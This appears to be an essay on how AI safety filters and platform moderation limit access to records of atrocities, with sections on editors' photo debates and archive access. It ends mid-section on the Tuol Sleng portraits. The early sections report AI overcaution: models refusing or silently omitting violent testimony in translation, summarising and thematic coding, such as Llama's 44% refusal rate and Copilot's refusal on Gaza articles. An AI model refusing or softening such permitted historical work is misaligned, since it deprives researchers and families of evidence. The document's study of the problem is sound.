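# How AI harm-avoidance rules affect access to the record of historical atrocities

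## What counts as atrocity documentation, and how AI systems block it

AI developers and online platforms have general rules against graphic violence, hate speech and distressing material, and these rules sometimes restrict the photographs, testimony and papers that document massacres, genocides and war crimes. In *LLMs for Translation*, for example, Tekgürler (2025), a historian at Stanford, describes asking Google's Gemini to translate the memoir of an Ottoman prisoner of war. The English translation had gaps, many at passages about warfare and captivity and others at passages about sex.

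Gemini is a large language model (or "model"), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, translate, transcribe or summarise on request. A harm-avoidance rule hindered it. This is a general rule that requires an AI system or platform to withhold a class of content because it may hurt someone.

Atrocity documentation is any photograph, film, testimony or document that records real mass or political violence. It includes records made by perpetrators, and many archives would lose much of their material without them. After the SS destroyed the Warsaw ghetto in 1943, its commander Jürgen Stroop compiled a report for his superiors with daily tallies and an album of photographs, which prosecutors at Nuremberg later put in evidence. Staff at S-21, the Khmer Rouge prison in Phnom Penh, photographed prisoners on arrival, and some of those portraits are the only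 trace of the person. Perpetrators could photograph scenes that nobody else with a camera could reach. Their records are also the hardest for an automatic rule to classify, because the hatred in them is sincere. Without its archive label, a page of Stroop's report looks very much like the material that hate-speech rules are meant to block.

### What a user may ask for

A user may ask an AI system to find, transcribe, translate or summarise a document, or to describe a photograph, for example for a catalogue or a blind reader. In each case the record already exists, and the output points to it or restates it. Generating a new image is different because the result can look like a record without being one. In June 2025 the World Jewish Congress released a 23-second AI-made clip of Anne Frank sitting down to write. Axelrod points out in *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* that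 only one film of her is known, and the clip is not that film. A system that declined to translate her diary would have withheld evidence, but one that declined to make the clip would not.

Some developers draw a similar line. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models, as the blogger thezvi summarised them in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, treat gore as sensitive content that a model may produce only in appropriate contexts, but they let the model transform gory text that the user supplies. Transforming includes translating and summarising, so a rule can strictly limit invented violent scenes without blocking historians' usual requests.

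Omissions, where an AI system answers but leaves out or softens the violence in the source, are less obvious than refusals. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff had ChatGPT summarise survivors' testimony, and its summary of one child's account left out the mother who cut her own finger to give her dying daughter drops of blood. A safety rule may have had nothing to do with this. Any summary leaves things out, so an omission is much harder to trace to a harm-avoidance rule than a refusal is.

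### Where a request can stop

When a researcher asks a chatbot to translate a page of testimony into English, the response depends partly on a written policy in which the developer sets out what its models should and should not produce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. A policy blocks nothing until somebody builds it into a system, and this process is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the rules or teach something that contradicts them, and it can never cover every unusual case. The Model Spec also describes only the model, while the product that people use has further monitoring and enforcement.

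Developers train a model to follow the policy. They show it examples of good answers, then have people or other models rank pairs of answers, and the model shifts towards the kind that ranks higher. For requests that look harmful, the higher-ranked answer is often a refusal, in which the model declines to do all or part of what the user asked. This tendency to refuse becomes part of the model, so it carries over to the products that use it.

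For *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues asked two small Llama models to identify the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in and around Washington, DC. They ran the models, whose weights anyone can download, on university servers. Across 118 runs with varying prompts and settings, the models refused 44% of requests on average, most often because the accounts were too graphic. In some replies, they declined to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence". Most of the prompts presented the work as an anthropologist's research, but this did not prevent the refusals. Even a speaker's non-derogatory use of the n-word almost guaranteed a refusal.

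Community gun violence is not an atrocity in the sense above, and both models were small even for 2024, so the 44% is a poor guide to what a current large model would do. The mechanism does carry over, as does the finding that the share of requests refused had almost no correlation with how many of the human coders' themes a run recovered. Someone reading only the finished list of themes could not have told how much material was missing. Zhu and colleagues call this "narrative erasure".

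Many services also put a content filter around the model, a separate program that scores text or images for kinds of harm and blocks what scores too high. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines its filters as classifiers on the company's servers that check both prompts and replies. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model never receives the pasted testimony, so its ability to understand the page doesn't help. If the filter blocks the reply, the model has already written the translation, but the filter discards it. On Google's cloud service, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the reply then arrives with an empty text field and a code giving safety as the reason. A person at a keyboard will probably notice this, but a script working through thousands of pages may not detect it, and Tekgürler warns that code which skips errors moves on to the next sentence.

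The last place material can be blocked is the platform that hosts it. The platform's moderators or software can remove a post, video or account (a takedown), or leave the item up behind a warning screen that the viewer must click through. Some platforms have a documentary exception, which permits otherwise banned material when someone shows it for news, education, history or the exposure of abuses. A takedown restricts access more than a model's refusal does, because no other system can find or translate a video that is gone from the web.

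Users often cannot tell which of these stopped them. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise two published pieces on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot refused, citing blocked content, and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny suggests that a developer instruction, a rule about hazardous information and a rule about graphic material may all have contributed to the refusal. Like any user, El Touny could only guess at the cause, and the account covers one person's experience with two documents.

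### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A filter can score a text on how likely it is to be harmful and on how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might be rated more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes something more severe. Google's developer interface blocks text based on probability alone, while its cloud service by default considers both measures and blocks text if either is high enough. This matters for testimony because it describes severe events whatever its purpose.

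In the following invented example, a filter scores four sentences for violence from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold.

| Sentence | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The trucks reached the village at noon." (testimony) | 0.10 | pass | pass | pass |
| "They lined the men up at the ditch and shot them." (testimony) | 0.72 | block | block | pass |
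| "I will shoot you all tomorrow." (threat) | 0.80 | block | block | block |
| "Your family should think about what comes next." (veiled threat) | 0.35 | block | pass | pass |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks both the open threat and the testimony about the ditch. Blocking the testimony is a false positive, meaning that a filter or moderator wrongly treats permitted material as prohibited. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lets the testimony through. But no threshold blocks the veiled threat while allowing the testimony, because the filter scores the testimony as more likely to be prohibited. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better scorer.

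Suppose the filter is off and the model itself declines to translate the sentence about the ditch. This is an over-refusal if the developer's policy allows the translation. But if the policy forbids descriptions of graphic killing in every context, the model has followed it, and any complaint should be about the policy.

Microsoft Foundry, a service for running AI models, grades violent text as safe, low, medium or high. Its documentation says the safe level includes terms related to violence in contexts such as education, media and history, but the medium level includes "Historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification". By default, Microsoft blocks text graded medium or high in both prompts and replies. A sober sentence about Treblinka could therefore be allowed or blocked, depending on which definition the classifier learned better, though the default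 setting would block it under the plain wording of the medium definition. Customers can change the setting, but the labels may not help them. Microsoft describes the low threshold as the "least restrictive", which looks backwards because that threshold flags the most text.

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google leaves the adjustable filters off unless a developer turns them on, citing the models' "inherent safety". Protections against a few core harms, including those to child safety, always stay on. If a recent Gemini model declines to translate testimony for a developer who has kept the defaults, the cause is more likely its training than a filter.

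### Use and mention

Stroop boasted in the title of his report that the Jewish quarter of Warsaw was no more. A historian who quotes or translates the title repeats his words without sharing the boast. Philosophers distinguish between using hateful or violent language and mentioning it, which includes quoting, translating or describing it. A filter that scores words without their context cannot tell use from mention, because the words are the same. The difference depends on who is speaking, to whom and why, and translating sentence by sentence removes most of that information before the text reaches the filter.

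In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models confuse mentioning harmful language with using it. They used hateful posts and false claims, each paired with a reply that rebutted it. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, wrongly labelled about 9% of the rebuttals of hate as hate speech and about 10% of the rebuttals of misinformation as misinformation. The error rate was 16% on replies that GPT-4 had also failed to recognise as mention and 5% on those it had recognised, which suggests that failing to recognise mention contributes to the mislabelling.

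GPT-4 mislabelled 25% of the misinformation rebuttals that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not. The gap was wider for hate speech, though the sample was too small to be sure of it. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, since people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language. This is a problem for historians, who ordinarily use quotation marks to distance themselves from a source.

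Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are dated, but the remedy is probably a more lasting result. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention with a few examples, and had it reason step by step before answering, its false positives on rebuttals of hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. It still caught 78% of the real hate speech, down from 80%. This suggests that a system can learn the distinction with little effort if its developer teaches it.

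Translation is a less clear case than quotation. Tekgürler considers it debatable whether translation counts as mention, but notes that the two have much in common. A translator writes the hateful sentence out again in another language, often without quotation marks. Courts need such translations when a witness repeats what an attacker shouted.

### Rules that catch history by accident

The rules described so far are generic, so they should treat a passage about a shooting at a ditch the same way whether the ditch was in Ukraine or in Guatemala. A rule written to hide a particular event blocks the subject itself, whether or not the text is graphic. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for example, declined to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. One rough way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is to ask a question that involves no violent detail, such as the year of the killings or the name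 of the army unit. A rule aimed at the event will block such a question, while a rule against graphic violence will not.

The test is only rough, because generic filters can be uneven by accident. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of rebuttals of hate speech against Jews and about 1% of rebuttals of hate speech against women. They attribute this to the model reacting to the names of certain groups wherever they appear. A filter that reacts this way could block more of the record of the Holocaust than of other atrocities, even if nobody intended it to.

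## The editors' argument over atrocity photographs

Newspaper and magazine editors had to decide whether to print pictures of the dead long before anyone wrote rules for AI systems, and many of them explained their decisions in public. Those who publish say photographs let readers witness a crime, make it harder to deny and put pressure on governments. Those who hold pictures back point to the dignity of the dead, who cannot consent, and to their families' grief. They also worry about voyeurs, about readers who grow numb, and about killers who want an audience. Many of these arguments are about consequences, so they can be tested against real cases, if only roughly.

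### Witness and denial

In August 1955, two white men in Mississippi abducted and murdered Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy from Chicago. After police recovered his mutilated body from a river, the local sheriff tried to bury it quickly, according to the Searchable Museum's *Who Was Emmett Till?*. Relatives stopped him, and Till's mother, Mamie Till, brought the body home and chose an open casket. She also gave newspapers and magazines a photograph of the corpse. UMBC's *The Power of a Photograph* quotes her as explaining that she could not bear the thought of people being horrified by the sight of her son, but that the alternative was worse because "we had averted our eyes for far too long".

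*How Photos Became Icon of Civil Rights Movement* (Dewan, 2005) reports that a small magazine, *The American Negro*, printed a picture first. *Jet*, a national magazine with a Black readership, followed with two in its issue of 15 September. Its reporter Simeon Booker remembered thinking at first that it was a horrible picture. The issue sold so well that *Jet* had to reprint an issue for the first time. No mainstream publication ran the photographs, not even those whose editorials later condemned the verdict.

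The photographs could prove only that somebody had killed a boy with great brutality, not who the boy was. Mourners at the viewing in Chicago could compare the face with a portrait of Till in a straw hat, taped to the coffin, but the photographs had to be supplemented by his great-uncle's identification of the body. An all-white jury acquitted the two men, and the foreman said the jurors had accepted the defence's argument that the body was too disfigured to identify and that civil rights groups had planted it. DNA tests confirmed the identification in 2005, long after the killers had admitted their guilt in a paid interview.

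In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003), the American critic Susan Sontag writes that the standard response to a photograph of an atrocity by one's own side is, like the jury's, to say that somebody staged it or that the victims did it to themselves. Many Serbs maintained throughout the siege of Sarajevo that the Bosnians had shelled their own market. Pictures seem to do more to keep an event in mind than to persuade committed deniers. Sontag observes that atrocities with few well-known images, such as Germany's extermination of the Herero in Namibia in 1904, seem more remote than those with many.

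A dispute in France was about the more basic question of whether a photograph can serve as testimony to genocide at all. At Auschwitz-Birkenau, the SS forced a group of Jewish prisoners, the Sonderkommando, to dispose of victims' bodies. In August 1944, members of the group secretly took four photographs beside a gas chamber. Two show corpses burning in the open air, one shows naked women among trees, and the last shows little except branches. Prisoners smuggled the film to the Polish resistance in a tube of toothpaste.

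When a Paris exhibition displayed the photographs in 2001, the art historian Georges Didi-Huberman wrote in its catalogue that the prisoners had risked their lives to make the killing imaginable, and that later viewers owed them the effort of looking. Gérard Wajcman and Élisabeth Pagnoux attacked the essay in *Les Temps modernes*, a journal edited by Claude Lanzmann, whose nine-hour film *Shoah* (1985) contains no archive footage. They objected that no photograph shows the killing inside a gas chamber, so a viewer who treats these four as images of the Holocaust mistakes a fragment for the whole and may take a voyeur's satisfaction in it. They also thought the genocide needed no photographic proof. Lanzmann had gone further in 1994, saying he would destroy an SS film of people dying in a gas chamber if he found one.

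Didi-Huberman answered in *Images in Spite of All* (2003) that a fragment is still evidence, and that testimony is partial too. His point about cropping is probably the most useful for an archivist. Two of the photographs have a wide black border because the photographer hid in the dark gas chamber and pointed the camera out through its doorway. Later publishers trimmed the border to make the figures larger, which removed the evidence of where he had stood.

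Wajcman's warning about fragments also applies to much better-known pictures. Sontag repeats Hannah Arendt's remark that the films and photographs from the liberated camps mislead because they show heaps of starved bodies, whereas the working death camps gassed people and burned their bodies immediately. This is a good reason to explain the pictures to viewers but a weak reason to withhold them, since viewers who never see them don't learn about the gas chambers either.

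### Pressure and numbness

People who saw the Till photographs remember being affected by them. *Emmett Till and the Impact of Images* (Adams, 2004) quotes the Mississippi activist Margaret Block, who saw them at 11 and could not sleep. She and others resolved to change things if they ever got the chance. Her account supports both sides, since the photographs distressed a child and helped to make her an activist. Christopher Metress, who edited a book of documents on the case, told Dewan that countless Black people describe the *Jet* photograph as transforming them, while white people of the same age do not, because they didn't read *Jet*. But the murder and the acquittal would have caused anger without any photograph, so nobody can say how much of the effect was due to the picture.

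Kenneth Jarecke's photograph of a burned Iraqi soldier is a rough example of what happens when a country's editors decline to publish a picture. At the end of the 1991 Gulf War, Jarecke was travelling with an American military press pool when he came upon a bombed convoy. One soldier had died trying to pull himself out of his truck, and his charred face and arm were still in the windshield. Rare Historical Photos quotes Jarecke as saying he took the picture because otherwise people like his mother would think war was what they saw on television.

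A wire editor in the United States judged the picture too disturbing and pulled it from distribution to American newspapers and magazines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Photograph Focuses Unwanted Attention on Realities of War*. The military had not stopped it. *Time* magazine also declined it. The *Observer* printed it in Britain on 3 March, to the outrage of many readers, and *Libération* printed it in France. It first appeared in print in the United States that summer, in *American Photo*, too late to have much impact, according to DeGhett (2014) in *The War Photo No One Would Publish*. Jarecke had expected editors to want a picture that contradicted the popular story of a clean war.

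Harold Evans, a former newspaper editor who was then running Random House, defended the *Observer* with an argument "for realism, not for pacifism". Evans supported the war. He thought that a war could be just only if the people who approved it understood what it involved, and that readers who closed their eyes to the consequences could not be acting morally. This defence is strong because it makes no prediction about public opinion. A reader could look at the dead soldier, go on supporting the war, and still have the understanding Evans thought a citizen needed. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that printing the picture in America would have changed policy. British readers did see it, and the best-documented result was anger at the newspaper.

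Sontag had doubted such claims for decades. Her essay *In Plato's Cave*, which opens *On Photography* (1977), makes the best-known case that photographs of suffering numb viewers. In it she recalls coming across photographs of Bergen-Belsen and Dachau in a California bookshop in July 1945, when she was twelve, and says that nothing she saw afterwards affected her as deeply. She reasoned that photographs shock when they show something new, so each repetition weakens the effect. After thirty years of such images, she thought, socially concerned photography had deadened conscience at least as much as it had roused it.

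In the same essay, Sontag argues that a photograph can strengthen a moral position, or help one that is forming, but cannot create one. Her example is the Korean War. Americans saw hardly any pictures of what their bombing did there, but she thought seeing them would have made no difference, because most people already regarded the war as just.

In 2003 Sontag wrote that she was no longer sure of the numbing argument and asked what evidence there was that photographs lose their force. She pointed out that believers do not grow tired of the Crucifixion, and that Iranian audiences weep at the martyrdom of Imam Hussein however often they have watched it. She now put more of the blame on television, which trains people to change channels, and on helplessness, writing that "it is passivity that dulls feeling." She suggested that people abroad stopped watching the war in Bosnia because their leaders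 kept telling them that nothing could stop it.

The cause of the numbness matters to anyone writing a rule. If repetition makes people numb, withholding some pictures might keep the rest effective, but if helplessness does, withholding pictures removes information without addressing the cause. Sontag gave no data for either view, and psychologists have since run experiments on the question. She also dropped her earlier call for an "ecology of images", because no "Committee of Guardians" was going to ration horror. Harm-avoidance rules now do ration it on some services, though they are meant to spare users distress rather than to preserve the power of the remaining images.

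Susie Linfield's *The Cruel Radiance* (2010) attacks Sontag and the critics who followed her for distrusting photographs so much that they taught people to look away. Linfield criticises John Berger's essay on pictures of agony from Vietnam. Berger thought that a viewer who sees a stranger's worst moment feels personally inadequate, and that this private shame displaces the political question of who is waging the war. Linfield replies that the Vietnam photographs instead mobilised opposition to the war.

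Linfield's reply is too quick. American polls had found majorities calling the war a mistake since 1968, four years before the most famous of those photographs. The picture joined a movement that already existed, which fits Sontag's claim about reinforcement rather well. Linfield is more convincing when she says that refusing to look has become a way of feeling virtuous. According to a review by the National Book Critics Circle (2011), she admits that pictures of "bottomless, impotent suffering" sometimes make her impatient with the victims, partly because photographs of people resisting are so scarce.

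### Consent, dignity and the families

Mamie Till could speak for her son, but most of the dead in atrocity photographs have nobody in the newsroom to speak for them, and editors have not treated them alike. Sontag traces the American habit of hiding the faces of the country's own dead. When *Life* broke a long taboo in September 1943 with a picture of three soldiers killed on a beach in New Guinea, none of their faces was visible. By contrast, in November 2001 *The New York Times* ran three colour photographs of a wounded Taliban soldier pleading with his captors and then dying at their hands. Sontag remarks that he too presumably had relatives who might see them. In her account, readers are more likely to see the faces of the dead when the bodies are in more remote places.

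A general rule that hides every identifiable corpse has the advantage of treating Americans and Afghans equally, provided that the people or software applying it are consistent. An editor who judges each picture separately can easily give more weight to a family that resembles the readers' own.

Families' wishes can also conflict with the public's need for information. In 2002 a Boston weekly briefly posted a video of the murder of Daniel Pearl, an American journalist whom militants had kidnapped in Karachi. People debated whether his widow's wish to avoid more pain outweighed the newspaper's right to publish. Sontag complains that both sides discussed the video as though it contained only the killing, when it also included the killers' political accusations and a list of demands, which a viewer might learn from. An editor could have published the demands without the footage of the murder,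 which would have met much of the widow's objection.

Editors sometimes find such a substitute. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 came down over Ukraine in July 2014, *The New York Times* removed pictures of dead passengers from an online story and used photographs of wreckage. DeGhett accepts that decision, but she thinks American editors were wrong about Jarecke's soldier. One plausible difference is that nobody doubted the passengers were dead, while much of the Gulf War coverage had made it easy to forget that the bombing killed people.

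Editors often compromise by publishing a picture of someone shortly before death rather than a picture of a corpse. The communication scholar Barbie Zelizer examined such news pictures in *About to Die* (2010). She argues that having to imagine what follows engages viewers' emotions but also lets them picture some other ending, so an image can move them while leaving them with only a vague idea of what happened. The portraits from S-21, the Khmer Rouge prison, are an extreme example. They show no wounds, but Sontag found them sickening because the viewer faces the prisoners from the position of the man who photographed them for their killers.

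Some people in such pictures want strangers to look. Sontag reports that the residents of besieged Sarajevo wanted photographers to record what was happening to them, although they resented an exhibition that put their pictures next to others from Somalia. Ariella Azoulay, an Israeli theorist of photography, bases her account in *The Civil Contract of Photography* (2008) on this wish. She describes a photograph as a relation between the person in it, the photographer and everyone who later sees it. She holds that no government controls this relation, so a stateless person can use a picture to make a claim on viewers as fellow citizens. Cole (2019) writes in *What Does It Mean to Look at This* that such images make viewers ask what they themselves did to create the conditions for the suffering.

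Azoulay's account shows that withholding a picture can override the wishes of the person in it, just as publishing can. But it does not mean the photographer had consent when none was given, and the S-21 prisoners had no chance to make a claim on anybody.

### Pictures that serve the perpetrator

Perpetrators often take photographs for their own purposes. White Americans photographed lynchings as souvenirs and sold some of the pictures as postcards, some of which show spectators grinning beside the body. When a New York gallery exhibited the pictures in 2000, critics feared that the exhibition would attract voyeurs and humiliate the victims again. Its defenders said that people had an obligation to examine the pictures to understand racism as a system of belief. Sontag took both arguments seriously. She noted that the display turned its visitors into spectators too, and asked what it would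 teach them that they did not already know. One answer is that the spectators' faces show how openly ordinary people took part.

The decision over the Abu Ghraib pictures was harder, because the abuse was recent and a war was going on. In 2003 American guards at the prison, near Baghdad, photographed themselves abusing and humiliating Iraqi prisoners. The army announced an investigation in January 2004 in a short press release that attracted little attention. That spring CBS News obtained some of the photographs. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the network to wait, because there was heavy fighting in Iraq and militants were holding American hostages. CBS waited two weeks. After learning that Seymour Hersh was about to report on the abuse in *The New Yorker*, it broadcast the pictures on 28 April, blurring the prisoners' nakedness.

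Almost every argument against publishing applied. The prisoners had not agreed to the pictures, which were part of the abuse, and the broadcast gave insurgents material for propaganda. But the army's written announcement had changed very little, whereas Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised before Congress within ten days of the broadcast. He told the senators that the photographs had made the abuse vivid in a way that words had not. Few cases better support the claim that pictures put pressure on governments, because the public had the written announcement three months before it saw the pictures. Even so, the courts-martial that followed mostly convicted low-ranking soldiers.

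In 2009 President Barack Obama opposed releasing more photographs of detainee abuse, arguing that they would add nothing to the public's understanding and would endanger troops. A person can accept the first broadcast and still agree with Obama, because the value of another picture depends on what people already know.

A month before the CBS broadcast, insurgents in Fallujah killed American contractors, and a crowd gathered beneath the burned bodies on a bridge. The Columbia Journalism Review's *One Day in the War of Images* describes the photograph of the scene as a display by people who had posed the bodies to communicate something. Printing it spread their message, but it also gave American readers useful information that contradicted the official account of how the war was going.

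Propagandists can use photographs that other people took. Sontag reports that during the fighting between Serbs and Croats in the early 1990s, both sides handed out the same photographs of dead children at their briefings, with different captions. A true photograph can also mislead by accident. In July 2025 *The New York Times* ran a front-page picture of an emaciated child in Gaza, Mohammed Zakaria al-Mutawaq, with an article about starvation there. After publication, the newspaper learned from his doctor that he also had pre-existing health problems, and it added an editors' note saying so. Critics, including Israeli officials, accused it of misleading the world. The newspaper stood by its reporting that children in Gaza were starving. Nobody had shown the picture to be false. The mistake was leaving out the boy's medical history, and no rule about graphic content would have caught that.

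### The napalm photograph and Facebook

In June 1972 a South Vietnamese aircraft dropped napalm near the village of Trang Bang, and a photographer took a picture of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running down the road, naked and screaming. The Associated Press hesitated to distribute the picture because of the nudity, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), but then made an exception. Newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages.

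Forty-four years later the Norwegian author Tom Egeland included the photograph of Kim Phuc in a Facebook post about seven photographs that changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it. Egeland then posted Kim Phuc's criticism of the removal, and Facebook suspended him. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* shared the story with the picture, Facebook asked the newspaper to take the picture down, then deleted the post within 24 hours, before the editor had replied. Facebook also deleted the picture from the page of Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, who accused the company of editing history, as Solsvik and Abutaleb (2016) report in *Facebook reinstates Vietnam photo after outcry over censorship*.

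*Aftenposten*'s editor-in-chief, Hansen (2016), replied in *#DearMark*, a front-page open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He accused Facebook of making rules that did not distinguish child pornography from famous war photographs, and then of applying them without room for judgement. He wrote that an editor has to weigh each publication separately, and that algorithms written in California should not take over that duty. He asked what Facebook would do in a new war if children were the victims of barrel bombs or nerve gas.

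A person on Facebook's moderation staff made the first removal, not an algorithm as Hansen had claimed, according to *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies* (Toh, 2016), which carries a Reuters investigation. That person had followed the rules. Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove. Although the trainers knew it was historically important, they told staff to delete it because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without consent.

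Each of those reasons is respectable, but together they produced a bad result. Kim Phuc could not have given meaningful consent at nine, but she was 53 in 2016 and objected to the removal. The staff had no way to take that into account. The company received more than a million complaints a day and told its moderators to follow a thick rulebook with as little discretion as possible. Users could not appeal the removal of an individual post. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, had told NPR (2016) that "Context is everything", but only senior executives could act on context.

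Facebook first defended the removal by saying it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. It reversed its decision the next day, 9 September. In a statement quoted in Fortune (2016), the company cited the picture's "status as an iconic image of historical importance" and said that the value of sharing it outweighed the value of removing it. The following month it promised to allow more newsworthy material that broke its rules, according to ITPro's *Facebook might stop censoring some newsworthy content*.

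Iconic status is a poor test because it protects only pictures that are already famous. The Associated Press had to judge this photograph before anyone had seen it. Hansen had asked about a photograph of a burned child from a current war, which would not have been iconic. His own proposals had a similar gap. He wanted Facebook to treat editors differently from other users, which would have helped *Aftenposten* but not Egeland, a novelist writing about history on his own page.

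In 2025 the documentary *The Stringer* disputed the authorship of the photograph, which the Associated Press had always credited to its staff photographer Nick Ut. The film argued that a Vietnamese freelancer, Nguyen Thanh Nghe, took it and that the agency's photo chief in Saigon ordered the false credit. Ut denies this. The agency investigated and kept his credit, saying it had found no definitive evidence for a change, while World Press Photo suspended its attribution to him. The dispute affects the caption and Ut's reputation, but neither side doubts what happened on the road.

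### Questions that editors ask

The editors in these cases often reached opposite decisions, but their arguments turn on a handful of questions that a general rule against gore or nudity leaves out:

- **Whom does the picture show?** An editor can ask whether a relative might recognise the person, and whether the paper would print a similar picture of one of its own readers.
- **Who has consented?** The person in the picture may be alive to ask, as Kim Phuc was. Otherwise a parent or spouse may have a view.
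- **What does it prove?** A photograph may establish that a killing took place without establishing who died or who was responsible.
- **What context goes with it?** This includes the caption, the full uncropped frame, and the purpose of whoever took it.
- **Would a less graphic image do?** Wreckage can stand in for bodies if nobody disputes the deaths.

An image filter that scores only how graphic a photograph is can't resolve any of these questions. It would probably pass the S-21 portraits, which seriously raise the question of consent, and block Jarecke's photograph of a soldier whom nobody could recognise. A language model could in principle do better, because a user can tell it where a picture comes from and why they need a description. It would still have to act on that information, which the models that Zhu and colleagues tested often failed to do.

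A picture editor can choose another photograph from the same day, but a translator has only the witness's words, and softening them would leave out part of what the witness said.

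## How archives decide who may see records of atrocity

Archivists can show a record to some people, show only part of it, or show it later, whereas a newspaper editor either prints a photograph for everyone or leaves it out. Archivists also normally keep the records they close, so a later archivist can reopen them.

### Degrees of access

The International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012) defines access as the availability of records for consultation, which depends on legal permission and finding aids. A finding aid is a catalogue or inventory that lists what an archive holds. A file that is legally open but not listed in any finding aid is therefore inaccessible in practice.

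The main options have different benefits and costs:

| Measure | How it works | Whom it helps | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open publication | Anyone can see the record, usually online | People who did not know it existed | Strangers can reuse it however they like |
| Reading room | Readers register, come in person and follow rules on copying | People in the record, since mass copying is harder | Readers who cannot travel are shut out |
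| Vetted researchers | Staff approve each application | People in sensitive images | Staff judge whose purpose is good enough |
| Redaction | Staff black out names or details | Witnesses who were promised secrecy | Relatives cannot search for a name |
| Delay | The file stays closed for a set number of years | Living people who appear in it | Survivors and perpetrators may die first |
| Content note | A warning comes before the record | Readers who would rather not look | Some readers may turn away |
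| Description without display | Words replace the picture | The person pictured | Readers cannot check the description |

Archives often combine several ways of controlling access. Harvard's Peabody Museum consults descendant communities about which images to put online, according to its *Collections Access Considerations*. Researchers can apply for a login to see sensitive images that are not in the public catalogue.

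Many records are hard to reach because they have not been digitised. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, by Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes that major libraries have typically digitised less than 10% of their collections, and that archives and museums have digitised even less. Researchers can therefore see most documents only in a reading room, whatever the documents contain.

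Delays can have exceptions. French law closes police and court files for 75 years, or 100 if they concern minors or someone's sexual life, but a reader can ask for earlier access. In December 2015, the French government opened many wartime police and court files to everyone ahead of schedule, though this was still 70 years after the war and too late for most of the people who had lived through it.

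### The right to know

United Nations documents support the case for opening such files. In 1997 the French magistrate Louis Joinet drew up principles on combating impunity (the failure to bring perpetrators to account) for a UN human rights body. Diane Orentlicher, an American law professor, revised them in 2005.

*Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005) lists the right to know first, before the rights to justice and reparation. Under this right, whole peoples are entitled to the truth about past atrocities and the reasons for them. Victims and their families are also entitled to learn how the violations happened and what became of anyone who died or disappeared. The families' right never expires and does not depend on a court case.

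States have a duty to preserve archives and make them accessible. Orentlicher says one purpose is to prevent denial, and she calls for penalties against anyone who removes, destroys, conceals or falsifies records. Victims' relatives should get access so they can claim their rights, and accused people should get it so they can defend themselves.

Historians should have access too, subject to "reasonable restrictions" that safeguard the privacy and security of victims and other individuals. This wording covers a witness whose neighbours might take revenge but contains nothing about readers who might find the testimony upsetting. Orentlicher adds that formal access requirements "may not be used for purposes of censorship."

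Her treatment of false records is also useful for perpetrators' files. A person named in a state archive may challenge what the file says about them. The archive then keeps both the original document and the challenge, cross-references them, and supplies them together. Readers can still use a secret policeman's lie about a prisoner as evidence of what the police did, and they receive the prisoner's answer with it.

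These principles are guidelines for governments, not a treaty. Orentlicher's definition of archives covers records from state agencies, courts and truth commissions, so it doesn't apply to a company that runs a chatbot or a video platform. The principles also don't give anyone a right to have a document translated. They still set out carefully which reasons for restricting access are legitimate, and the three cases below test those reasons.

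### Closed for decades in Bad Arolsen

The Arolsen Archives, in Bad Arolsen, Germany, grew out of the Allied effort to trace people missing after the Second World War. Until 2019 they were called the International Tracing Service. Their camp registers, forced-labour records and files on displaced people contain information on about 17.5 million individuals. The International Committee of the Red Cross ran the institution from 1955, supervised by a commission that eventually had eleven member states.

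For decades the staff answered enquiries from victims and relatives but kept almost all historians out. German officials defended this on privacy grounds. The Nazis had recorded prisoners' illnesses, alleged crimes and supposed homosexuality, and publishing such entries could embarrass survivors or their children. Privacy was a serious reason, of the kind Orentlicher accepts. But families were also badly served, because hundreds of thousands of enquiries piled up and some survivors died waiting.

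The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and survivors' groups campaigned for access. Germany dropped its opposition in April 2006, and the archive opened to researchers in November 2007, after all eleven member states had ratified the change. Those states could also receive digital copies, which ended the archive's monopoly on the records. In May 2019 the archive put about 13 million documents online.

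Redacting names would have been a poor compromise at the Arolsen Archives, because most people go there looking for a name, and a transport list without names is useless to them. A narrower restriction, such as withholding medical notes while a survivor was alive, would have addressed much of the privacy concern without closing the whole collection to historians.

### The portraits from Tuol Sleng

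The Tuol Sleng museum, on the site of the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh, put prisoners' portraits on display soon after the Khmer Rouge fell in 1979, and relatives came to look for family members among them. The dispute was about how the portraits were used outside Phnom Penh.

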